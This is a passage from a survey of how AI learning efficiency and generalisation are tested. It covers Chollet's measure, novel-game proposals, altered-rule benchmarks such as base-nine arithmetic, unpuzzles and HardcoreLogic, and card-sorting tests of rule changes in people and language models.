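Chollet's formula covers only what goes into a system and what skill comes out, not how the system learns. Ying and colleagues, including Chollet, want to test the learning process too. They start from research suggesting that people adapt quickly because they build mental models from little experience and revise them as they go. Most AI tests either check for fixed models learned from large datasets or record only final performance. They argue that researchers therefore need tests in which a system has to build a new model while it plays.

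A world model, in their sense, is an internal representation of an environment's objects, rules and causes, which a player can use to predict what an action would do. They divide it into levels. An instance model Ω₁ describes the present game, while more abstract models, Ω₂ and upwards, hold principles that apply to many games and make some instance models more plausible than others. When the player observes evidence e, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of the whole model:

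P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × …

Suppose a player has seen a blue key open a blue door. Based on other games, the player gives an 80% probability to the rule that keys open only doors of their own colour, and 20% to the rule that any key opens any door. The player tries the blue key on a red door, and it opens. If the door had a 1% chance of opening under the first rule and was certain to open under the second, the odds become (0.2 × 1)/(0.8 × 0.01), or 25 to 1 in favour of the second rule. Trying the key on another blue door would not have helped the player choose between the rules, because both predict that it opens. Ying and colleagues think choosing informative experiments like this is central to learning from few attempts.

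They therefore propose tests built from "novel games", in which the rules, the properties of objects or the goals are at first unknown, hidden or changing. A new level of a familiar game, or the same game with different settings, would not count. Average people should be able to learn the games, and a good collection would require different kinds of model, including models of what other players want and believe. Some games would give no instructions, while others would offer a tutorial or a character to imitate. Because a game stops being novel once players or developers know it, the researchers want a process that keeps generating new ones.

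They suggest scoring a system by how many plays it needs to reach average human performance, and also studying how it explores and what it has understood. In an earlier experiment they describe, human players explored in a targeted way, while a standard deep-learning agent wandered without focus. Testers can also examine a system's model of the game more directly. In AutumnBench, an existing test, the player explores without a goal, then has to fill in hidden parts of the screen, spot events that break the rules and make plans.

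The proposal differs from Chollet's definition in what it counts as good learning. Under Chollet's definition, a system that learned fast by an unfamiliar method would score as well as one with a clear model of the game. Ying and colleagues expect fast learners to need adaptive world models, but they acknowledge that the question is open and that a very large system might adapt without one. If one can, a test that examined internal models could give it a lower score merely for learning in an unhuman way, a risk that counting plays avoids.

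Counting plays has a different weakness, because it includes only the experience a system gains inside the game. A language model may have read descriptions of thousands of games before it starts. Chollet's formula includes that knowledge in P or E, while a count of plays leaves it out and relies on the game being unlike anything in the model's past. The researchers also restrict players' prior knowledge less tightly than the ARC tests do, since they want some games to use language and social cues. This makes the tests more like ordinary life, but makes learning harder to separate from prior knowledge.

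*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) was a first attempt to produce a large supply of games. A language model rebuilt 100 popular titles from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam, and people helped refine them, at about half an hour per game. The researchers compared 106 people with seven AI models over two minutes of game time. The best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score.

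That average is a geometric mean, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply. A model that scored 20% on two-thirds of the games and 1%, the lowest score the calculation allows, on the rest would average about 7%. The actual results were close to this: the models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and typically reached 10–30% of the human level on the rest. The games were also adaptations of well-known ones, and the models received a description of each, so the rules were less hidden than in the 2025 proposal. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer systems have since overtaken.

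### Quantities that nobody can compute

Chollet's formula is hard to apply in practice because it relies on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no program can compute for every task. Finding a shorter program lowers the estimate of that length, but there is no general way to prove that it is the shortest. Generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two such lengths, so an estimate of it can be too high or too low.

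One reply is to replace the lengths with something a computer can calculate. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, did this with a "g-index". They wrote solutions as diagrams of connected steps and compared the diagrams, giving a distance between 0 for identical solutions and 1 for solutions with nothing in common. They then defined generalisation difficulty as exp(10 × distance). On average, their programs for searching Google were 0.297 from programs for saving search results to a file and 0.852 from programs for scheduling a job. By these averages, a system that had learned to search would face a difficulty of about 19 in learning to save results and about 5,000 in learning to schedule a job.

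The factor of 10 accounts for much of that gap, and the researchers chose it, like the formula's other constants, based on trends in their experiments. They also treated prior knowledge as a fixed constant. This made the index easy to calculate, but it left out one of the two ways of gaining skill in premise 1. The index would make no adjustment for a model that began with far more relevant knowledge than another.

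Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, stayed closer to Chollet's idea. They considered a very broad set of possible solutions, took those that fit the training data perfectly, and asked what fraction of these also work on new cases:

difficulty = −log P(works on new cases | fits the training data).

If one in 1,024 of the solutions that fit the training data also works on new cases, a learner needs 10 bits of further guidance, which must come from its built-in assumptions. The researchers estimated that learning new categories of simple images from a few examples needs more such guidance than classifying complex images with plentiful data. This supports the distinction between difficulty and generalisation, because the task with simpler images needed more guidance.

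For those estimates, Boopathy and colleagues made strong simplifying assumptions, such as that images of each class lie on a separate sphere in an abstract space. They say they aimed to capture general trends rather than precise values. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) estimates the required guidance more directly, without using an upper bound, but the result depends on the initial set of possible solutions. So researchers can compute useful quantities related to Chollet's for some tasks, but nobody has a way to calculate his formula for a leading language model.

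Even if the lengths were exact, the tester would still have to decide when learning begins. The forgetful Sudoku system scored about 0.09 because the formula counted its repeated practice. If the tester started measuring after the system had mastered ordinary Sudoku, the system would already hold 1,000 of the 1,400 bits, so P would be 0.71 and the wasted practice would not be counted. If the system then learned the arrow rule on first reading, it would score 0.29, the same as the efficient learner. The problem is much larger for language models, because a tester can treat their original training as either experience or prior knowledge.

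In practice, the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculation. Following it means controlling what players know beforehand, choosing tasks whose solutions differ from earlier ones, and counting how much experience each player needs.

### Tasks and priors centred on people

An average over tasks depends on which tasks are included. Chollet chose tasks that people can do and proposed comparing machines with people who have the same kind of basic knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues object that human abilities are a narrow set shaped by evolution, so a system that matches them isn't general. Chollet wrote that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, a description Goldfeder's group calls a contradiction in terms.

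Goldfeder and colleagues also dispute the argument by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, that brains are general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They answer that people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This answer fits the spirit of Chollet's definition, which concerns how much a learner achieves with limited experience. It gives a reason to avoid the word "general", but little reason to avoid measuring efficiency. Goldfeder and colleagues also use speed of learning to measure their own alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this kind of intelligence can learn to exceed people at any human task and can learn useful tasks beyond human reach.

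But they leave "useful" undefined, so a tester who adopted their measure would still have to choose tasks. No choice is neutral, because no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible task (the "no free lunch" theorem). Choosing human tasks is therefore defensible as long as researchers describe the result as efficiency at learning the kinds of thing people learn. A system that quickly found patterns in a hundred dimensions, which no person can picture, might do badly on such a test and still be a remarkable learner.

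*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of artificial general intelligence. It grants that Chollet's definition is hard to satisfy just by accumulating training data, but warns that the definition may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, calls existing definitions of intelligence human-centred, and warns that a phrase like "learn well" can mean different things for people and for AI systems. The phrase can be ambiguous even when comparing two machines, if their learning curves cross. Suppose one system reaches 60% skill after 10 games and stops improving, while another needs 30 games to reach 60% but gets to 95% after 100. The first learns more efficiently if the required skill θ is 60%, but it never reaches a θ of 95%. Chollet's formula fixes θ for each task, so the choice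 of θ can reverse a ranking. Publishing whole learning curves would reveal such reversals.

### Skill however a system obtained it

Someone who needs a protein's structure or a bug fixed may not care how a system acquired the skill to help. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which made dramatic gains because its designers aimed it at a single scientific task. They argue that a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources. Judged on skill alone, AlphaFold was a great success, and how quickly it could learn an unrelated task is irrelevant.

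ARC Prize replies that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. This doesn't answer the user's point, because it gives no reason for someone with a fixed task to prefer an efficient learner to a skilled specialist. It does support a separate measure for people with other questions, such as how a system would cope with work nobody has prepared it for.

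Testing how efficiently a system learns new tasks is justified even if intelligence involves more than efficient learning, as long as efficient learning is one sign of it. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that it is, but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

Interest in a system's skill also overlaps with interest in how quickly it learns. A company may process the same form millions of times a year, so even very expensive training pays for itself. If the form changes every month, the company has to collect new examples or accept errors each time, and a system that relearns quickly becomes more valuable than one with a slightly higher score on last month's form. If high skill on the old form reliably predicted quick relearning, the company could still choose by skill alone. Experiments are needed to test whether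 it does, and in the simplest ones researchers tell the system exactly which rule has changed.

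## Tests that state an altered rule

To test whether a model's skill depends on familiar rules, researchers can change one rule of a task the model does well, tell it about the change and compare its scores on the two versions. They call the changed version a counterfactual task because it departs from what people normally assume. A model that has learned a general method should score about the same on both versions, while one that relies on remembered answers, or on habits that work only under the usual rules, should score lower on the changed one.

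A model may score lower on an altered task because the task is harder in itself, or because the model treats the change as a misprint and answers the usual question. People might also do worse on it. A drop in score is good evidence of what Wu and colleagues called "reciting" only if the test's design rules out these other explanations.

### Base-9 addition and altered chess

In 2023 Wu and colleagues used the method to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM-2 on eleven tasks. All four models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

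One task was to add two-digit numbers. Wu and colleagues give the example 27 + 62, which is 89 in base ten. Base nine uses the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column is 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes nine, so the answer is 100. GPT-4 was right more than 95% of the time in base ten and less than 20% of the time in base nine, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*.

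GPT-4 might have failed only because it overlooked the instruction, so Wu and colleagues also asked a much simpler question whose answer depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next. After 18 comes 19 in base ten but 20 in base nine, so a model that answers 20 has understood which base to use. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did much worse on the altered tasks. Weaker models sometimes failed the checks, which makes their lower scores on the altered tasks harder to interpret.

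In the chess task, the model had to judge whether short openings were legal after knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. In the opening 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6, both players advance a pawn and then bring out a knight. It is one of the most common openings in ordinary chess but is illegal after the swap. The opening 1 e4 e5 2 Ng3 Nb6 is legal only after the swap. A model that judges openings by familiarity will get both wrong. For the check, the model had to say where the knights and bishops start.

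The card game SET provided a clearer example of a changed rule. In the ordinary game, three cards form a set if, for each of four features, such as the number of symbols, they are all alike or all different. In the altered game, exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number of symbols. If two cards show one symbol each, the third must also show one in the ordinary game, but two or three in the altered game.

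Scores fell on all the altered versions, though they mostly stayed above chance. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap between base ten and bases 9, 11 and 16 but did not close it. As the sums got longer, accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases, as one would expect if GPT-4 had memorised many base-ten sums.

A less often quoted result is that models that did better on an ordinary task usually did better on its altered version too, and task variants that were easier under the old rule were also easier under the new one. Wu and colleagues concluded that ordinary tests remain a useful indicator, and that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4, which was the best model at working out positions from compass directions but also lost the most when the directions changed.

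### When the altered task takes more work

Some of the eleven changes made the task longer. In one, the model had to name a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. Many musicians would recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, while the original task requires only the recall. The extra step could lower the score even if the model understood both versions of the task perfectly.

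Extra steps matter because errors accumulate, as Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without error about 61% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time. The researchers found that even reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, failed at simple but tedious tasks such as counting how often several words appear in a long passage.

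Extra steps alone can't explain a fall from 95% to 20%. If every step were equally reliable, that fall would require about 31 times as many steps (ln 0.20 / ln 0.95). Converting two numbers from base nine to base ten, adding them and converting the answer back takes more steps than adding them directly, but nowhere near 31 times as many. So GPT-4's steps in base nine must have been less reliable, as one would expect if its skill was partly specific to base ten.

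A cleaner solution is to change the rules without adding work. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty shoot-out in which each team shoots five times. A model reads the commentary and names the winner. Under the ordinary rules, each hit scores a point and the higher score wins. In one variant a team scores by missing, and in another the lower score wins. Other variants replace points with ice creams or cars, or have the players shoot a net into a ball.

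Suppose two teams take five shots each, and Team A hits three while Team B hits two. Team A wins under the ordinary rules, but if misses score instead of hits, Team B wins three to two. The reader counts ten shots and compares two totals in either case, so any drop in accuracy has to come from the unfamiliar rule.

*Absurd World* tested 14 models on 100 questions per rule set. The twelve ordinary models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were right about 90% of the time. They made more errors when misses scored, especially if the ball and net had also swapped places. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and an Nvidia version of Llama 3.1, got everything right. These results support the claim that unfamiliar rules alone can cause errors, but the effect was modest in ordinary models and absent in reasoning models. Because the task is so easy, the perfect scores do not rule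 out a weakness that would appear in longer problems.

Albright and colleagues also report that adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered scores. That comparison isn't fair, because they drew the questions for this condition from the half that models had found hardest.

### Complexity and new rules in HardcoreLogic

*HardcoreLogic* compares harder puzzles with altered ones most directly, because the same models attempted both. Liang and colleagues tested 21 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All of them did worse on the changed puzzles than on the originals, and average accuracy fell from about 64% to about 35%.

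To separate the causes, Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of change lowered accuracy in each game. They treated a model's accuracy as a baseline plus a separate term for each change, and fitted those terms to the open models' results. The results below are their estimates averaged over the games.

| Kind of change | Number of games | Average effect on accuracy (percentage points) | Largest effect |
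|---|---|---|---|
| More possibilities to search | 6 | −39 | Binario, −74 |
| Looser clues or tighter constraints | 5 | −12 | Zebralogic, −34 |
| Unusual form | 5 | −12 | Sudoku, −23 |
| Altered rule | 4 | −13 | Minesweeper, −30 |

Enlarging the search lowered the models' accuracy about three times as much as altering a rule did. This counts against the view that familiar rules make a problem a poor test. If models solved ordinary puzzles mainly by recalling patterns, and new rules revealed this, then bigger puzzles under the old rules should have lowered accuracy less than new rules did. Most of the altered-rule puzzles also needed more search, so the −13 probably includes some effect of added complexity and overstates the effect of the rules themselves.

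The three-to-one ratio has no wider meaning, though, because it depends on how large the researchers made each change. In Binario, the solver fills a grid with zeros and ones. Going by the median number of possible fillings, a typical original puzzle had 6 empty cells and a typical enlarged one had 47. A smaller increase would presumably have lowered scores less. The open models were also limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens, and unfinished attempts counted as wrong, which especially penalises long puzzles.

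The averages also combine very different results from different games. Scores on Skyscraper fell only four points under its altered rule, but they were already low. The best open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved fewer than 2% of ordinary 6 by 6 Skyscraper puzzles. Minesweeper scores fell 30 points under an altered rule that reduced the search, compared with 25 points for larger boards and more mines. Replacing the digits in Minesweeper with letters barely lowered scores, so the models could evidently cope with unfamiliar symbols.

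The results also depend on how one classifies the changes. In Sudoku, the "unusual form" category includes irregular boxes, which alter a rule. When the researchers refitted their estimates using only puzzles with a single kind of change, that category, by then chiefly irregular boxes, lowered scores by 52 points. Larger grids and more empty cells lowered them by 53. The researchers count an extra constraint in Binario as added complexity, although it is also a new rule. It lowered scores by about two points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. So some new rules lower scores as much as a big increase in complexity does, while others have little effect.

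The researchers also classified 50 errors from each of four models, using a vote among three AI models to assign the labels. In gpt-oss-120b, 38% of the errors were invented facts and 28% were exhaustive searches that became unmanageable. Only 8% came from applying a familiar method where it did not fit, and 10% from misunderstanding the puzzle. The labelling models agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that this strong model failed on unfamiliar puzzles mostly because it did not carry out long reasoning correctly.

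### Answers that fit the old rule

A wrong answer can be evidence of whether a model tried to apply the altered rule. When the task is 27 + 62 in base nine, an answer of 89 probably means the model added in base ten, while 110 probably means it attempted base nine and made a mistake.

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, looked for such reversions in school arithmetic. They argue that "true generalization is not just solving harder problems but adapting to new rules". Their program takes sums from a well-known set of school problems and applies one of nine changes, such as making the plus sign mean multiplication, adding a constant to every result, or reversing the digits of every number. When digits are reversed, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 01, which is 322, and reversing that gives the answer, 223. The program generates fresh questions for each test, so a model can't have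 memorised them.

Each test set had 405 questions. In one condition the prompt stated the rule, and in another the model had to infer it from examples. With the rule stated and no examples, GPT-5 scored 83.7%, the open model Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7% and GPT-4o mini scored 71.4%. With neither the rule nor any examples, nearly every model scored just under 20%, because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. For instance, if 1 and 2 swap meanings, 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20, or 233, which translates back to 133, the ordinary answer.

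Adding 512 examples to the stated rule raised GPT-5's score to 96.4%. If the model had been reciting ordinary arithmetic despite a clear instruction, it is not obvious why examples would have removed most of its errors. The instructions may not always have been clear. For example, a rule about reversing digits can leave it unclear whether to reverse the answer too, and one example would show which is meant.

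When the rule was not stated, GPT-5 reached 87.2% accuracy after 512 examples and GPT-4o mini reached about 47%. Models given few examples often reverted to ordinary arithmetic. As they received more, these errors became rarer, and errors in carrying out the altered rule replaced them. Rules that took several steps were far harder than a simple change to the result. *MATHEMAGIC* therefore contains evidence of both recitation and ordinary difficulty, which a single accuracy figure would mix.

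O'Brien and colleagues also compared two versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. Given 64 examples but no stated rule, the general version scored 34.7% and the version trained for mathematics scored 20.4%, no better than it would have scored by doing ordinary arithmetic. This supports the argument that training can improve a model's skill in a domain without making it more adaptable. But GPT-5, which is far better at ordinary mathematics than either version, also did best on the altered arithmetic, so skill and adaptability need not conflict.

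### Famous puzzles made easy

Another way to exclude added difficulty is to make the task easier. Malek and colleagues made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles that made the answers obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". One of the original puzzles has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver has to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

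They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the remainders when the counts are divided by 3 all shift by the same amount. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ from one another. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and the remainders would all be 0.

The unpuzzle changes the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15, which matches the number of yellow ones, so the two colours can pair off and all turn maroon. Models that did well on the original puzzles did poorly on such trivial versions, often because they repeated steps from the harder solution. The models included OpenAI's o1 and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the best reasoning models of early 2025.

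For 64 of the unpuzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic in a different setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. Every model did better on these versions than on the matching unpuzzles. The models could therefore handle the logic, but their memory of the famous puzzles interfered on the unpuzzles.

This is strong evidence that familiarity can cause errors, but the models may have either missed the edit or noticed it and assumed that the user had miscopied a famous puzzle. Chatbot users make many typing errors, so guessing what they meant is often helpful. The football version can't separate the two explanations, because a reader has to recognise the original before suspecting a misprint. Testers could separate them by stating in the question that the numbers are correct, or by asking the model to restate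 the question first.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took more care over how the puzzles could be interpreted. They made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, checked whether models were answering the question as written, and reworded any puzzle that had an unintended but valid answer. They also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to allow fewer answers. They tested eleven models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between October 2024 and May 2025. The best of these were nearly perfect on the original puzzles but much worse on the variants, where they often confidently gave the original puzzle's solution. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the variants.

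Unpuzzles keep the original puzzle's rules. The chameleons change colour exactly as before, and only a number is different. So a model can fail on a new instance of an old problem by reciting a memorised answer, and can fail more badly than it does when a prompt spells out a strange scoring rule. Changing a rule can expose memorised answers, but an easier puzzle that closely resembles a famous one may expose them better.

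### Unfamiliar chess positions

Chess lets researchers vary how familiar a position is without changing the rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) prepared 500 familiar, 500 intermediate and 500 unfamiliar positions. The familiar ones had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games. The intermediate ones came from ten random moves by each side, and the unfamiliar ones came from placing pieces on the board at random.

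Each model was asked for the best move, and the clearest result was how often the moves were legal. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 gave a legal move in 97% of familiar positions, 79% of intermediate ones and 35% of unfamiliar ones. With moderate reasoning, it gave a legal move in every familiar and intermediate position and in 87.6% of unfamiliar ones. At their lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 52% of unfamiliar positions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 72%. Claude's figure is inflated because 40% of its answers for those positions hit a length limit, and it falls to 54% when those answers are excluded.

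Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules that make a move legal are the same in every position. But random placement also changed how often those rules apply. The player to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions with check, compared with 0.9% of those without.

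GPT-5 almost always moved the pieces correctly on strange boards when it had time to reason, but it often mishandled check. Unfamiliarity probably contributed to the errors with check. GPT-5 made a legal move in all 17 of the intermediate positions that involved check. If it had failed at the 21.9% rate, the chance of getting all 17 right would have been about 1.5%. However, the random boards may have contained more awkward checks, and 17 positions is a small sample.

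The quality of the moves is harder to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues measured it in centipawns (hundredths of the value of a pawn) lost compared with the best move. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost about 12 centipawns per move in familiar positions and 299 in unfamiliar ones, a 25-fold increase. But the average loss of Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person, also varied about 14-fold between kinds of position, from 4 to 54. A mistake loses more centipawns when many pieces are exposed, so a large part of the increase in GPT-5's loss may have nothing to do with memory.

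The researchers suggest that written-out reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each extra reasoning token brought a smaller relative gain in unfamiliar positions. But in their own results, reasoning also raised the share of legal moves on unfamiliar boards from 35% to nearly 88%, which is hard to explain this way because there were hardly any remembered positions to amplify.

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) shows more directly how a good score can reflect narrow training. Tang trained a very small model on 13.3 million puzzle positions, each with its best move. The model found a correct move in 81.7% of test positions from checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, which is more than a hundred times larger and was trained on a broad range of chess material, found one in 27.9%. A second small model, trained on positions from whole games, found one in only 2.2% and usually failed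 to give a legal move.

Tang takes this as a sign that puzzle skill comes from matching patterns in puzzles. However, the second model trained on only about 55,000 positions, roughly 240 times fewer than the first, so limited training could explain much of its failure. The first model's result does show that a model trained for chess puzzles can score high on them with very little general ability.

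### Which explanations remain

The designs differ in what they can exclude, and in how recent their models are.

| Study | Strongest models tested | Does it exclude added difficulty? | Does it exclude a suspected misprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Partly | Yes, where models passed the check |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Only extra search, and only in Minesweeper | Yes, the prompts state the new rules |
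| O'Brien and colleagues | GPT-5 | No | Yes, when the prompt states the rule |
| Albright and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Yes | Yes |
| Malek and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | No |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Commercial models up to May 2025 | Mostly | Partly |
| Pleiss and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 | Partly | Yes, there is no familiar original |

Models can also be compared with people, but most of the evidence about people is thin. Wu and colleagues hypothesised that people would also do worse on altered tasks if they had to hurry, but could manage given enough time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that people clearly outperformed the models on the altered puzzles. Pleiss and colleagues had no human players, but they cite an experiment in which experts and novices looked for checks on boards that showed letters instead of the usual symbols. The letters slowed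 both groups, but both still made errors less than 1% of the time.

If people also lost accuracy in base nine, that would show that someone can understand a rule and still score lower when it is unfamiliar. The models could still be reciting, since people rely on habit too. A fair comparison would therefore give both people and models plenty of time and check whether the extra time eliminates the drop in accuracy.

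For models, longer reasoning often closes much of the gap in accuracy between the usual rules and altered ones. The reasoning models in *Absurd World* made no errors, and GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned for longer. In *HardcoreLogic*, models with stronger reasoning generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy. GPT-4's sharp drop in accuracy in base nine is therefore a poor guide to how later models perform. But reasoning models still failed on unpuzzles in 2025, so longer reasoning didn't always prevent reciting.

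More recent results are scarce. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable. The scores are for long answers about chains of consequences, so they don't measure how far performance drops from an ordinary task. They also don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

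None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, whose scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam contribute to the dispute. The high scores on hard problems therefore come from newer models than the failures under altered rules. Researchers would have to give a recent model both kinds of test to find out whether it still loses accuracy when a stated rule changes.

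## When the rule changes in the middle of a task

In most of the tests described so far, researchers told the model which rule they had changed. When a rule changes without warning in the middle of a task, the solver also has to notice from its results that the rule it has been following successfully no longer holds. It then has to give up the old rule and work out the new one. A system could be good at learning rules from scratch and still be slow to abandon one that used to work.

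A rule change is easier to notice when the solver makes it. In the puzzle game Baba is You, the rules are words on the board. If the player pushes FLAG, IS and WIN into a line, touching the flag wins the level, and pushing one of the words away cancels the rule. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) tested older models on 14 levels. GPT-4o did best, but it sometimes proposed breaking rules that the level made unbreakable. A change is harder to notice when it comes without warning. A new level can serve as a warning, as in the games of ARC-AGI-3, which introduce mechanics level by level.

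### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Psychologists have studied this case since the 1940s with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sees four cards, showing for example one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and has to match each new card to one of them. A hidden rule determines whether to match by colour, shape or number. The player learns only whether each match is right, and after a run of correct answers the rule changes without notice.

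| Trial | New card | Hidden rule | Player matches by | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three red circles | Colour | Shape (blue circles) | Wrong |
| 2 | Two blue triangles | Colour | Colour (blue circles) | Right |
| 3–6 | Four more cards | Colour | Colour | Right |
| 7 | Four green crosses | Number | Colour (green stars) | Wrong |
| 8 | One yellow star | Number | Colour (yellow crosses) | Wrong |
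| 9 | Three blue triangles | Number | Shape (red triangle) | Wrong |
| 10 | Two red crosses | Number | Number (green stars) | Right |

The mistake on trial 7 doesn't measure flexibility, because the player could not have foreseen the change. On trial 8 the player matches by colour again, although the feedback has just ruled colour out. Psychologists call this perseveration, which means continuing to follow an old rule despite evidence against it. The mistake on trial 9 is sensible, because shape could still have been the new rule.

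### Experts and beginners

In 1989 the psychologists Frensch and Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. A change to bridge can be superficial, such as new names for the suits, or structural, such as a different way of deciding who leads. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that deep structural changes gave the experts more trouble than the novices, while changes to what the players saw hurt the novices more. The usual explanation is that experts' procedures have become automatic through practice and are therefore hard to suppress.

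The experts still outperformed the novices in the altered game, so any extra loss was smaller than their initial lead. Their skill was partly tied to the old rules, but much of it carried over. *Expertise as mental set* describes an experiment that found a similar weakness in accountants. After reading about a new tax law that disallowed certain business deductions, experts were less likely than novices to apply it correctly.

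Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. This is a good objection to the claim that experts are inflexible within their own field. It does not help us learn how far skill survives a change of rules, because the experts' loss of familiarity is what we want to study.

Habits can also block a solution when no rule has changed. In an experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, people measured out water with three jugs. For example, with jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solver fills the largest jug, then pours off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After five problems with this solution, people were given jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The old method works, but 23 − 3 is much quicker, and over 80% missed it. On a later problem that only the short method could solve, 64% failed,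 compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long method.

Bilalić and colleagues tested this effect in chess, using positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. But stronger experts were less affected, so within a game whose rules stayed the same, greater skill went with greater flexibility.

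People can also reason sensibly about a game in which they have no skill. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 121 board games, almost all new to the participants. The games resembled noughts and crosses but had different boards, numbers of pieces per turn or winning conditions. One was played on a 5 by 5 board, and a player who got three in a row lost. Before playing, 238 people estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw and, if it didn't, how likely the first player was to win.

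A computer model that simulated about six quick games, looking only one move ahead, accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average estimates, which is about as much as the noise in the estimates allowed. A model that searched about five moves ahead accounted for only 65%. For the 78 games where the researchers could calculate the result of perfect play, that result accounted for 62% of the variation.

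So people can draw useful conclusions from new rules with no practice and very little search. But all the games involved the familiar move of placing a piece on an empty square, and nobody had to unlearn a rule that had just been working.

### Language models sorting cards

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave the card-sorting test to ten models and eleven people. Five correct answers in a row completed a rule, and the score for each rule was five divided by the number of turns taken. A player who gets only the first answer wrong under each rule therefore scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

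On the easier version, with the cards described in text, eight of the ten models scored between 0.76 and 0.85. GPT-5 scored 0.848 and never returned to a rule that the feedback had excluded. People averaged 0.815 from memory and 0.859 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models always could. In this setting, the best models of 2025 therefore handled unannounced changes about as well as people. However, the instructions had warned both groups that the rule would or might change, which made a wrong answer easier to interpret.

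GLM 4.5V, an open model, showed the clearest perseveration, on a harder version of the task that added background colour as a fourth possible rule. It found the first rule in about seven turns, and once it had followed a rule correctly three times in a row, it made no further errors until the next change. But it completed only three of the eight rules on average. It followed an excluded rule on 68% of the turns where the feedback had excluded at least one.

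A high rate of such errors can have other causes. When Haznitrama and colleagues showed the cards as images, the score of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.841 to 0.107, and it followed excluded rules on 32% of the relevant turns. It had made no such errors when the cards were given as text, so it probably had trouble reading the images. Automatic notes listing recent guesses and feedback tended to help models on the harder image version, but the improvement was just short of statistically significant.

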